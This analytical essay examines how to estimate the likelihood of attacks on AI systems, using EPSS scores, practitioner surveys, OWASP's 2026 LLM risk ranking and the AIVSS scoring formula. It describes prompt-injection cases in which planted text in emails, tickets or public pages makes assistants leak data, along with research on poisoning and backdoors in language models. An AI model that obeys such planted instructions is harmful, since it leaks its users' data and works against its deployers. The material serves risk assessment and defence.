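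The current version is EPSS 5, which Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced for release on 15 June 2026. It scores every published CVE, more than 318,000 in total. Empirical Security, which trains the model, tests whether flaws that attackers exploit rank above the others. On this test, a random ranking would get about 0.025 and a perfect one 1.0. On data from May 2026, version 4 got 0.514 and version 5 got 0.633.

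A policy of fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 or higher can include more than half of all published flaws, though attackers exploit only a small fraction of them. A team that starts with the flaws that have the highest EPSS scores can fix as many of the exploited ones with far fewer fixes overall.

A model can rank flaws well and still give poor probabilities. Halving every EPSS score would leave the order and the 0.633 unchanged. Empirical Security reports that it also improved calibration in version 5, but its announcement gives no figure. A new version can greatly change the score of a single flaw. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* (2026) shows one flaw's score rising from 0.04% to 0.71% on the release date, probably because of the new model rather than a sudden interest among attackers.

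### What EPSS needs before it can give a number

EPSS scores entries in the CVE catalogue one at a time, using facts about each entry as inputs. It therefore cannot score an attack class without an entry of its own, such as prompt injection against email assistants in general.

Once a vendor publishes such a flaw and it has an entry, the model can give a probability, but only by applying what it has learned from other flaws. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the scores as averages, which should approach the true rate over many flaws with the same features. A new flaw in a common web server resembles many others with a known history, but the first AI flaws in the catalogue resemble few. They may share a vendor and a weakness category with hundreds of ordinary flaws, in which case the score mostly reflects how often attackers use those.

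Sensors also miss attacks they can't recognise. An internet sensor can detect a known attack on a web server because the malicious request arrives over the network in a recognisable form. But a prompt injection can be a few sentences of ordinary English in a private mailbox, and the company that runs the assistant may be the only one that can see it working. If nobody reports the attack, the training data record the flaw as unexploited. The model then gives similar flaws low scores, and later checks against the same data make those scores look accurate.

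Without entries or observed attacks, EPSS can't distinguish a rare attack from a common one that nobody is detecting, so a missing score doesn't mean that an attack is unlikely.

### EchoLeak's changing probability

EchoLeak has a CVE entry, so it has an EPSS score. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows the score rising from about 0.13% in early July 2025 to 0.37% by the middle of the month. It was 11.3% at some point in the first half of 2026. GCVE gives 7.17% for 16 November 2026, higher than about 94% of all EPSS scores.

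The score rose roughly ninetyfold to 11.3% in less than a year, for a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. Public exploit code might explain the rise. vuln.today dates its detection of such code to 17:25 on 20 February 2026, but OpenCVE gives the same minute for the last change to the flaw's entry in NIST's database. The time may therefore be when the entry changed rather than when someone published the code. The switch to version 5 could explain part of the later fall.

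None of this amounts to evidence that criminals used EchoLeak. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded exploitation as "none" three days after publication, and when the score stood at 11.3%, OpenCVE still showed the flaw as absent from CISA's list of flaws with known exploitation. (CISA's own judgement of the technical impact went from "partial" to "total" within those first three days, so Microsoft and NIST were not the only ones to differ over this flaw.)

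For another Copilot flaw, STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists the same CVSS values and the same 9.3 score, but an EPSS score of 0.52%, which put it at about the 40th percentile. The two flaws' EPSS scores may come from different versions of the model. Even so, flaws with identical severity scores can have very different estimated chances of attack, and a team that sorted by CVSS alone would rank them equally.

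EchoLeak's exploit-prediction score of 7.17% is of little practical use to a company that uses Copilot. The flaw was in a service that Microsoft hosts, so customers had nothing to patch. Someone may still try the old attack, and a sensor may count the attempt, but the attack should fail. The company wants to know how likely the next flaw of this kind is, and that flaw has no score yet.

### AI weaknesses without an entry

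Citing the CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability, NIST advises that something should not have a record if it has no impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot that helps someone plan a mass shooting may leak no data, alter no files and stay online throughout, so that behaviour would get no entry, however dangerous it is. Biased or false answers would usually be excluded for the same reason.

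Language models' general tendency to follow instructions in the text they read is also hard to catalogue. Each entry describes a flaw in a named product, as EchoLeak's does for Microsoft 365 Copilot. The broader weakness appears only as a category label, and EchoLeak's label covers all injection flaws, including those in software with no AI. An assistant that a company built for its own staff usually has no entry either, because there is no outside vendor to publish one and there are no other customers to warn.

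Missing safeguards are a borderline case. Wunder and colleagues included two weaknesses that make an attack easier but do no damage by themselves, such as a web server that reveals its version number. Under the official rules these should score zero, but fewer than one in ten participants gave them that score. An email assistant with no injection filter is similar, because the missing filter harms nobody until an attacker finds instructions that work.

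Attacks carried out with AI often involve no new flaw. A phishing email written by a language model exploits the reader's trust rather than a software flaw, so there is no CVE entry for EPSS to score. If a ransomware gang uses AI to attack a known flaw in hospital software, that flaw has an entry, and its EPSS score may rise as sensors detect more attempts. But the score doesn't distinguish attempts that AI made possible from those that would have happened anyway, so it can't be used to estimate uplift.

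People can still rate the severity of an uncatalogued weakness by hand, and OWASP's scoring formula for AI agents extends CVSS for that purpose. Estimates of how likely attackers are to exploit the weakness have to come from another source, such as the experience of people who build and defend AI systems.

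## A survey of 271 practitioners on the attacks that researchers study

People who build AI systems in industry mostly report low or moderate concern about the attacks that researchers study. They may be complacent, or they may be answering a different question. Researchers usually ask whether an attack works for someone who already has access to the model or its training data, while practitioners also have to ask whether an outsider could get that access at their own company.

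In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed practitioners about who can access which parts of their AI systems. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked directly on AI models or their data filled in an anonymous questionnaire. Participants with several projects answered for one, such as their favourite. The results appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2024.

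### Six attacks and the access they need

The survey covered the six attacks on AI systems that researchers had studied most. The last column below shows the share of participants whose system gave outsiders the access each attack requires.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Access needed | Systems open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Alters training data so that the model performs badly | Training data | 6.6% |
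| Backdoor | Alters training data so that the model misbehaves when an input contains a chosen trigger | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion | Changes an input slightly so that the model misjudges it, for example so that malware passes as harmless | Inputs, and in some versions the model itself | 34.6%, or 4.1% with the model |
| Model stealing | Sends queries and uses the answers to build a copy of the model | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
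| Membership inference | Works out from the model's answers whether a given record was in the training data | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Works out a sensitive property of the training data from the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Weights | 4.8% |

About a third of participants (32.8%) let outsiders send inputs to their systems and see outputs but nothing more, a quarter (25.1%) gave them no access, and only 1.8% gave full access. These percentages are of all 271 participants, including 68 who skipped at least one of the four access questions. Among the 203 who answered all four, 44% allowed inputs and outputs only, so the table probably understates access.

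For each of the six attacks, some real systems therefore give attackers the access they need, though this doesn't show how often attacks happen. But Grosse and colleagues also found that research often assumes attackers have more access than they would in practice.

In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered more. About 30% of participants used no public training data, and another 20% took less than a tenth of their data from public sources. Someone who planted poisoned material online could not have altered a tenth of these participants' training sets. The paper also reports that the 10–30% range was the rarest in practice, but this may partly be because the form offered no option between "10%-15%" and "25%-50%".

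Of 11 papers on evasion without access to the model, eight studied attacks that needed 100 to 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of participants had a query limit in that range, but the mismatch is smaller than this figure suggests, because an attack that needs 500 queries is also possible where the limit is higher or there is none. In total, such an attack is possible on about a quarter of the systems. An attack that needs fewer than 100 queries could be possible on up to 44%.

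Another 36.5% supposedly allowed no queries, but the lowest answer on the printed form is "<10", so some of these systems may allow a few. A few queries make little difference to model stealing, which takes many, but they could matter for prompt injection, which can take only a single email.

### From access to likelihood

Suppose a paper reports that a poisoning attack succeeds 95% of the time. That figure is a conditional probability, the chance of success if the attacker can alter the training data and tries to. The chance that a system suffers a successful attack this year also depends on whether an outsider has that access and whether anyone with access tries.

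In 1,000 systems like those in the survey, outsiders can reach the training data of 66. If attackers try to poison one in ten of these in a year, which is a guess, about seven systems are attacked and, at a 95% success rate, about six are poisoned. The probability that any given system is poisoned in a year is then 0.066 × 0.10 × 0.95, or about 0.6%. A researcher who says 95% and a practitioner who says 0.6% can both be right, though their numbers differ by a factor of 150, because the researcher is estimating how often attempted attacks succeed and the practitioner is estimating how often systems are successfully attacked.

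Neither number is much use to a particular company, which can find out whether its own training data are open. The 0.6% is an average over companies whose data are open and companies whose data aren't. If a company's data are open, its estimate should be 0.10 × 0.95, or 9.5%. If they aren't, the chance of an attack by this route is close to zero.

The 6.6% is also uncertain. Participants reported whether third parties could access the data, not whether they could change them, so the figure is too high if some of the data were read-only. On the other hand, about 42% of the participants who kept their training data closed had taken some of it from public sources, where a stranger could have tampered with it first. If those systems count as reachable too, the number rises from 66 to about 370 in 1,000, and the overall probability rises to 3.5% with the other guesses unchanged. That is surely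 too high, because someone who posts poisoned material can't choose whose training set will include it. Still, broadening the definition of access raises the estimate more than fivefold, even though the attack itself is the same.

### Attacks that practitioners had met

In an earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether their AI systems had been circumvented. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning itself. The other 19 described data breaches or ordinary intrusions, such as the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency, or gave answers too vague to classify.

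Of the five, three were evasions, but the participants themselves doubted that two of these, both image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, were intentional. The other two were poisonings. In one, a partner company's employees who labelled the training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. An attack like that could easily be missing from the later survey's figures on outsiders' access.

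Participants' reasons fit the access explanation. Those who considered poisoning or evasion irrelevant most often said that no attacker could get at the data, and many doubted that anyone would want to. Participants who knew the research field rated the attacks as more relevant than other participants did, though they were not significantly more likely to have encountered one. Some participants reported high concern about a fictitious attack that the researchers had included as a check, though it scored well below the real ones overall. About 17% of participants rated the likelihood of an attack in the next 12 months as high or very high, and half rated it as low or very low.

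The survey may undercount attacks, because practitioners can't report ones they didn't notice. Someone who copies a model may send queries that look like a customer's, and membership inference does no visible damage. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations, found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect attacks on their models. A reported rate of 3.6% would mean a true rate of about 7% if practitioners notice half of all attacks, and 36% if they notice a tenth.

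In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they would be to notice an attack. The answers centred on 50 and varied too widely for the researchers to use. Detection is still a problem. According to Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline*, 8% of the organisations in IBM's 2025 study of data breaches did not know whether their AI had been compromised.

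The access figures partly address the objection because they don't depend on anyone noticing an attack. If fewer than 5% of systems expose their weights, attribute inference by outsiders can't be common, even if it goes unnoticed. But more than a third of systems were open to model stealing and membership inference, so the objection still applies to those two attacks.

Public records of AI security incidents were of little use at the time. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) could assemble only 32 incidents, even after adding newly collected cases to earlier reports. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) noted that there were still no practical standards for reporting them.

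### Who took part

The 271 participants came through personal contacts, social media and online communities for AI practitioners. About three quarters worked for companies headquartered in North America or Europe, and a third worked for companies with fewer than 50 employees. Grosse and colleagues give a margin of error of about 6%, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and this sample was not random. Some groups are also tiny, such as the 18 people (6.6%) with open training data.

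Participants could only report the routes into their systems that they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that real exposure may be higher. They also didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The results therefore describe people who built or trained models in 2023, and may not apply to a company that rents a language model and connects it to its employees' mailboxes.

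### When the model reads strangers' text

Outsiders can't reach the email assistant's training data, weights or outputs, but anyone who knows an employee's address can supply its inputs. In 2023, only 7.4% of participants reported this pattern of access. Grosse and colleagues recommended more research on attacks that work under these conditions.

Grosse later co-led a paper on attacks of this kind. In *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues argue that such attacks, which need no direct control over the agent, fundamentally change the threat model used for earlier AI systems. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) lists demonstrations against real products. Text in public documents made Google's Bard leak users' private conversations, and posts in public Slack channels made Slack's assistant leak information from private ones. Agents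 also have more and more ways to take in such text. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 published tools that let agents read or change outside systems.

Attackers can now reach systems like these, so the likelihood of a successful attack depends more on the number of attempts and their success rate, both of which can be low. In a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. They searched for known phrases, so they will have missed injections with unusual wording. In their 5,200 trials on 13 models, the models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time, and about 1% of the time or less when the input kept the page's structure. These figures suggest that an agent reading random web pages is at little risk, but they are much weaker evidence about the risk from an attacker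 who can repeatedly write to one company's assistant.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Newer surveys report far more attacks. Gartner (2025) found that 32% of 302 cybersecurity leaders had experienced a prompt-based attack on AI applications in the previous 12 months. This isn't comparable with the 3.6% in the 2022 survey, where checking participants' descriptions of the attacks cut the figure from 17.3%. Gartner's announcement doesn't mention any such check. Prompt attacks also include getting a chatbot to say something offensive, which may do the company little harm.

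IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that more than 20% of 602 organisations had suffered a breach targeting their AI models or applications, up from 13% in the 2025 study. All 602 had suffered a data breach, so this is another conditional probability. If 30% of all organisations had a breach in a year, for example, about 6% of all organisations would have had one that targeted their AI.

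The most common causes of the AI breaches were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92% of the affected organisations lacked proper access controls for their AI. This fits Pustozerova and colleagues' observation that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers to sophisticated attacks on a model. A likelihood rating for "attacks on our AI" should therefore include these ordinary methods of breaking in, which are not among the six research attacks.

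### Which ratings would change

The biggest change is for attacks through inputs alone. A team that rated these attacks unlikely in 2023 because outsiders couldn't query its model should raise the rating once the model reads email or web pages.

Poisoning also deserves a higher rating than the 2023 comparison implies, at least for language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The attack needed a nearly constant number of malicious documents, so the share it needed shrank as the dataset grew. An attacker who can't alter 10% of a training set may therefore still succeed. Nearly half of the participants in 2023 (48.1%) were also already fine-tuning other companies' models (training them further on their own data), and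 these models could carry backdoors from their original training data.

Attacks that need the model's weights are more likely against a company that builds on a model with public weights, because the attacker can download those weights. Model stealing is less of a concern for a company that rents its model from a vendor, because the vendor has more to lose. These changes in access don't show how often attackers take advantage of them. The 2026 incident record is a better guide to how often they do, and it also provides a check on the votes behind OWASP's ranking of language model risks.

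## OWASP's 2026 ranking of language model risks: votes against incidents

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that also publishes an older top ten for web applications. The LLM list first appeared in 2023, and many security teams use it to decide what to work on.

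The early editions relied on practitioners' judgement because there was little other evidence. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, recalls that the risks were purely theoretical when work on the list began. For the second version, his team surveyed application security practitioners about emerging risks that "may not be showing up in our data" (Malware News, 2024). The August 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) credits to hundreds of AI security experts, was the first to combine the practitioners' vote with a count of incidents.

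According to the security company ReversingLabs, three quarters of each entry's final score comes from a vote by hundreds of practitioners on which risks matter most, and one quarter comes from recorded incidents. The project leaders collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. They built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category, and found that 6,639 records had enough detail to sort.

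| Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text supplied to the model makes it act against its deployers' intentions | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The application exposes private or secret data | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | An outside model, dataset or software package is unsafe | 3 | 4 |
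| Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data the model learns from | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Requests use so much computing that the service fails or the bill soars | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | People or software act on a plausible wrong answer | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | Outsiders extract instructions that developers meant to hide | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search system that finds documents for the model leaks or misleads | 8 | 9 |
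| Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 | 10 |

A risk can fall in the ranking without becoming less likely. Improper output handling fell five places in the same edition that widened its definition. Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent. Four more entries each fell one place only because others moved above them.

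### Where votes and incidents disagreed

Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. If that is literally true, at least ten other risks had at least as many recorded incidents as prompt injection. The list includes only nine other risks, so OWASP must have left out at least one of those ten. If each incident was also counted in only one category, prompt injection accounted for at most 603 of the 6,639 incidents, or about 9%.

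Misinformation had the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incident count. The combined score moved it from ninth to seventh. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* plausibly suggests that security people think about attackers, while many recorded failures involved no attacker, only a wrong output that a person or another program relied on. Mend.io also calls these failures the most expensive, but an incident count doesn't measure cost.

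The votes and the incident data agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. In OWASP's September announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls excessive agency the clearest case of agreement. Companies had by then given many more models the power to send emails, change files and run code, so a rise makes sense. But the agreement is weaker evidence than if the two measures were independent, because the voters had presumably read about many of the same incidents. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, is sceptical of the high rank and argues that AI systems need agency to repair their own security holes. His argument is a reason not to limit agency, but it doesn't address how often agents with too much power cause damage.

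Unbounded consumption made the largest climb, from tenth to sixth. Mend.io attributes this to the vote.

### OWASP's explanation for the missing injections

The 2026 document explains prompt injection's low count: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the project leaders call this a "defense effect".

Some evidence supports this. Most attempts against recent models failed in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. A defence can also keep an attack out of the public record after the attack has manipulated the model. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that if a manipulated agent can access only one record instead of the whole database, the result is a log entry rather than a breach, and companies don't normally publish their log entries.

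Other evidence fits the defence explanation less well. Wilson believes that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. Companies have also been fighting data leaks for much longer than prompt injection, yet sensitive information disclosure still ranks high on incidents. For defence alone to explain the difference, companies would have to be far better at stopping injections than at stopping leaks, even though the purpose of an injection is often to leak data.

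OWASP takes the small number of prompt injection records as a sign of strong defences, and so as a reason to keep the risk ranked first. Thousands of records would also have been a reason to rank it first, so the low count can't be evidence for OWASP's explanation. The explanation may still be right, but checking it requires measuring the defences separately.

If OWASP is right, the likelihood of a successful injection is low at companies with good defences and high at those without them. Voters may have been rating the threat before any defence, while the incidents reflect the attacks that got through. Invicti concludes that teams shouldn't lower the priority of injection, which is sensible advice about keeping the defences. A well-defended company estimating how many successful attacks to expect next year should still use the lower figure.

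### Other reasons for a low count

A prompt injection may be recorded under another category. Suppose an email makes an AI assistant send a profit forecast to a stranger. The cause is prompt injection, the result is sensitive information disclosure, and the attack works because the assistant is allowed to email outside addresses, which is excessive agency. If a classifier can choose only one category, the other two go uncounted. The victim usually notices the leak first and may never find the email that caused it.

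The 2026 document itself has examples of this kind. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026) quotes one in which text planted in a support ticket makes a user's model copy out code repositories or dump a database. Eric's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (2026) describes the document's diagram of three rings, which has entry points on the outside, impacts at the centre, and between them "amplifiers" such as excessive agency, which turn a small failure into a serious one. One attack can pass through all three rings, so its category depends on which ring the person or program sorting it uses. Classifying attacks by impact would lower the count for injection and raise the count for disclosure, a pattern that the defence explanation does not easily account for.

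The choice of databases also affects the incident ranking. Vulnerability databases include flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, such as EchoLeak, but usually omit flaws in a company's in-house assistant. They seldom list a model's wrong answers, so most of the misinformation cases probably came from the database of AI harms. If so, misinformation's rank depends partly on how many records OWASP took from each database. The word "incident" also covers both flaws that researchers found and harm that somebody suffered, which are very different kinds of evidence about likelihood.

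Under-reporting could reverse the order of two risks if it affects one more than the other. Suppose 1,000 injections succeed in a year and 5% reach a public database, while 200 wrong answers cause harm and half reach it. The database would then hold 50 injections and 100 wrong answers, although injections were five times as common. Such a gap in reporting rates is plausible, because an injection can leave no visible trace, while a person who acted on a wrong answer often finds out.

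New reporting rules will help only a little. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours about a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*). The law covers products, not how companies deploy agents. A manufacturer would have to report such a flaw in an email assistant it sells, but a customer who lost data after giving the assistant too many permissions would not have to report the loss under this law.

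Classifier error is harder to judge without knowing how often the programs were wrong. Sorting the reports was difficult because the categories overlap and many reports are short. The project also set aside 1,075 records that lacked detail, which is more than the maximum number that could have involved prompt injection. Including them could have changed prompt injection's position in the ranking if injections were common among them, though there is no particular reason to think they were. Checking by hand can make a large difference, as it did in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues.

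The vote may be wrong instead. Prompt injection has been first in every edition, and people who use the list at work know that, so some may have voted for the risk they hear about most. Some also sell protection against the risks on the list, including Wilson, an executive at the security company Exabeam. Constantin advises reading Wilson's column about the new edition with both roles in mind. None of this shows that the voters were mistaken. The 2024 survey asked practitioners about risks missing from the data because they may notice a threat before anyone records it, and a vote is useful only if it sometimes differs from the record.

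### Data that would tell the explanations apart

These explanations make different predictions, so researchers could test them.

| Explanation | Data needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | The same test attacks on well-defended and poorly defended systems in real use, plus logs of blocked attempts | Many real attempts, with test attacks succeeding mainly where defences are weak |
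| Filing by result | A random sample of incidents, each with a label for its cause and another for its result | The count for injection rises sharply once causes count |
| Under-reporting | Confidential case files from insurers and firms that investigate breaches | Injection has a larger share of the private cases than of the public ones |
| Classifier error | A random sample sorted by hand, including some of the records set aside | People find many injections that the programs missed |
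| Voters following reputation | A vote on plain descriptions of attacks, with no category names or earlier ranks | Injection drops well below first place |

Test attacks are better than asking companies how many injections they have suffered, because companies with weak defences are probably also worse at noticing attacks.

Labelling a sample of incidents by both cause and result would be the easiest place to start, since OWASP already has the records and some practice at giving an incident more than one label. According to Claw Times, an OWASP round-up of incidents from early 2026 placed each one in two OWASP frameworks and found that prompt injection had become a practical way to leak company data. Filing incidents by result looks like the best-supported explanation so far, because it accounts for both the low count for injection and the high count for disclosure. Strong defences and under-reporting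 could also contribute, but only the tests could show how much.

### What the 75% weight does

In an invented example, the choice of weights changes which of two threats ranks higher. Threat P scores 0.95 on votes and 0.05 on incidents, so practitioners fear it but incident databases contain few cases of it. Threat Q scores 0.70 on both, so its total is 0.70 with either set of weights below. With OWASP's weights, P gets 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.725 and ranks above Q, but with equal weights it gets 0.50 and ranks well below Q.

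The two tie when the vote's weight is about 72%, so P ranks above the other at 75% and below it at 70%. Few people could justify choosing one of those weights over the other.

The project leaders give reasons for weighting the vote at around 75%. They regard the list as a consensus product, and they didn't want one noisy year of incidents to override practitioners' judgement. They say a 25% weight for incidents is enough to move an entry by a tier when votes and incidents differ widely. These are reasonable grounds for giving the vote more weight than the incidents, but they don't justify 75% in particular.

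"Noisy" also covers two different problems, variation and bias. Random variation would typically change a count of 600 records by about 25, which is small. A single year can be unusual in other ways, and more years of data would help with that. But if databases systematically miss injections, ten times as many records would have the same bias. Giving the incident counts a low weight limits the damage from this bias without correcting it, and also reduces the influence of counts for categories that the databases record well. OWASP could instead estimate the bias for each category, for example from the double-labelled sample, and adjust the counts before combining them with the votes.

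Votes and incident counts also have to be put on the same scale before they are added. Suppose the most common kind of incident has 1,200 records and scores 1.0, and the third most common has 120. The third scores 0.10 if scores are proportional to counts, but 0.80 if they fall by 0.1 with each rank. At a weight of 25%, that choice changes its final score by 0.175, seven times the margin by which P beat Q.

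### Likelihood and severity in one list

A higher place on the list would not mean a higher likelihood, even with perfect records and an agreed weighting of votes and incidents. OWASP asked practitioners what matters most, and they could reasonably vote for a risk because it is common, because it would be disastrous or because it takes up most of their working week. The incident count measures only frequency. Adding the votes to the incident count gives a priority score in which likelihood and severity can't be separated.

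The difference matters most for misinformation. Invicti imagines a coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer then spends three hours looking for the flaw. At $100 an hour, 300 such incidents cost $90,000. A single leak of customer data could cost $500,000 but would add only one to the count. Voters who placed misinformation near the bottom may have known that it was common but judged most cases to be minor, in which case they didn't disagree with the incident data. Asking voters separately how often each risk leads to harm and how bad the harm usually is would show whether they disagreed.

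A team responsible for an email assistant can still use the ten entries as a checklist of what could go wrong. It shouldn't assume in its own threat model that the top-ranked risk is very likely, because the ranking averages over companies whose systems give attackers very different access. The 2026 edition treats the model as a component inside an application, and refers readers to OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications once a model can use tools and keep a memory between sessions. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and can send its own fits that description at least partly, so the team would need both lists.

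## OWASP's scoring formula for AI agents

A CVSS score mostly leaves out how much the software around a flaw can do on its own. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds this factor for AI agents. In OWASP's example, a flaw lets an attacker send commands to a database. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email the results to a competitor, so OWASP scores it higher in the agent.

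*OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 of AIVSS to 19 March 2026. The security company Spektion still listed 0.8 as the current version in mid-2026 and described the system as early-stage. AIVSS is mainly for attacks on AI agents, though one of its worked examples is an attack carried out with AI, in which a deepfake is used to extort a chief executive.

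### The formula

The formula adds a number of severity points, which OWASP calls the agentic uplift, to the flaw's CVSS base score. "Uplift" here does not mean the help that AI gives an attacker.

agentic uplift = (10 − base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

score = (base + agentic uplift) × mitigation factor

The first term, 10 minus the base score, is the most the agent's capabilities can add to the score, and the factor sum determines how much of that they add. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if there is a proof of concept (a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough), and 0.50 if no exploit is known, which OWASP calls "unreported". The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The severity levels are the same as in CVSS: Critical from 9.0, High from 7.0, Medium from 4.0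 and Low below that.

The factor sum adds up the scores for ten features of the agent. An assessor scores each feature 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0.5 means the feature is present but limited. The last column shows OWASP's own scores for an example it calls tool misuse.

| Factor | Scores 0 if the agent | Scores 1 if the agent | Tool misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Needs a person to approve every action | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
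| Tools | Has no tools, or can only read | Has broad, powerful tools | 1 |
| Language | Takes only structured inputs | Plans and uses tools directly from plain-language prompts | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Bases decisions on broad signals from its environment | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Always does the same with the same input | Varies widely, with weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Leaves a full record of its decisions | Leaves no way to trace why it acted | 1 |
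| Persistence | Has no memory | Remembers across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | Uses one fixed account | Can switch roles or cross between customers' accounts | 1 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works in a complex network of agents | 1 |
| Self-modification | Can't change its own set-up | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0.5 |

In this example, an attacker types malicious instructions into a publicly reachable agent, which uses the company's internal code-generation tools to infect its systems. The base score is 9.4 and the factor sum is 9.0, so the uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97, or about 0.52. With no mitigation, the total is 9.92, which rounds to 9.9, a Critical rating.

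OWASP accepts only base scores from CVSS 4.0. Neither Microsoft's 9.3 for EchoLeak nor NIST's 7.5 can go into the formula, because both use version 3.1.

The previous release, OWASP's version 0.5, averaged the base score and the factor sum and then applied the threat multiplier. It gave the same tool misuse scenario 8.7. Averaging had an odd consequence, which shows up in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study that used version 0.5 to score 48 threats to a protocol for AI agents that shop and pay on a user's behalf. One threat was the reuse of a customer's signed payment authorisation. It had a base score of 8.9, but a factor sum of only 4.0 in the simplest set-up, so its final score was 6.3, or Medium. The same numbers in the version 0.8 formula give 9.3, or Critical. (The two versions' lists of factors differ slightly, so a full rescoring might change the sum.)

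Version 0.8 is better in this respect because a modest agent no longer makes a severe flaw look mild. However, its scores bunch near the top of the scale. OWASP's ten worked examples have base scores from 2.1 to 9.4 but final scores from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated Critical and three rated High.

### Room for disagreement over the factors

In the lowest-scoring example, an attacker gradually talks a long-running assistant into changing its goal, and the assistant starts giving inaccurate answers. The base score is 2.1, the factor sum is 6.5 and the result is 7.1, just inside High. The sum includes a full point for self-modification because the agent "updates its own goal state". But OWASP reserves a full point for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. A stricter assessor could reasonably give 0.5, which would lower the score to 6.7, or Medium.

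The deepfake example has a similar problem. It gets a full point for opacity because the deception is hard to detect, but OWASP defines opacity by whether anyone can trace the agent's decisions. These examples are meant to teach assessors how to score, so companies will probably interpret the factors inconsistently too.

In version 0.5, OWASP described its factor totals as "adjusted to align with the specified risk ranking". The team chose inputs to match a ranking it already had in mind, so the scores aren't independent support for it.

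### How much depends on the threat multiplier

The threat multiplier is the only part of the formula that directly reflects evidence of attacks. In version 0.5, OWASP said the multiplier was meant to show how likely exploitation is "right now". Its effect is easiest to see with a hypothetical flaw with a base score of 4.0, a factor sum of 8 and no mitigation.

| Known exploitation | Multiplier | Calculation | Score |
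|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers are using it | 1.00 | 4.0 + 6.0 × 0.8 × 1.00 | 8.8 (High) |
| Proof of concept | 0.97 | 4.0 + 6.0 × 0.8 × 0.97 | 8.7 (High) |
| Unreported | 0.50 | 4.0 + 6.0 × 0.8 × 0.50 | 6.4 (Medium) |

A proof of concept adds 2.3 to a flaw's score, and a real attack then adds another 0.1. Version 0.5 suggested a multiplier of 0.91 for unreported flaws and applied the multiplier to the whole score. Under that version, the invented flaw would have scored 5.82 with a proof of concept and 5.46 without one, before rounding, so a proof of concept now raises the score about six times as much.

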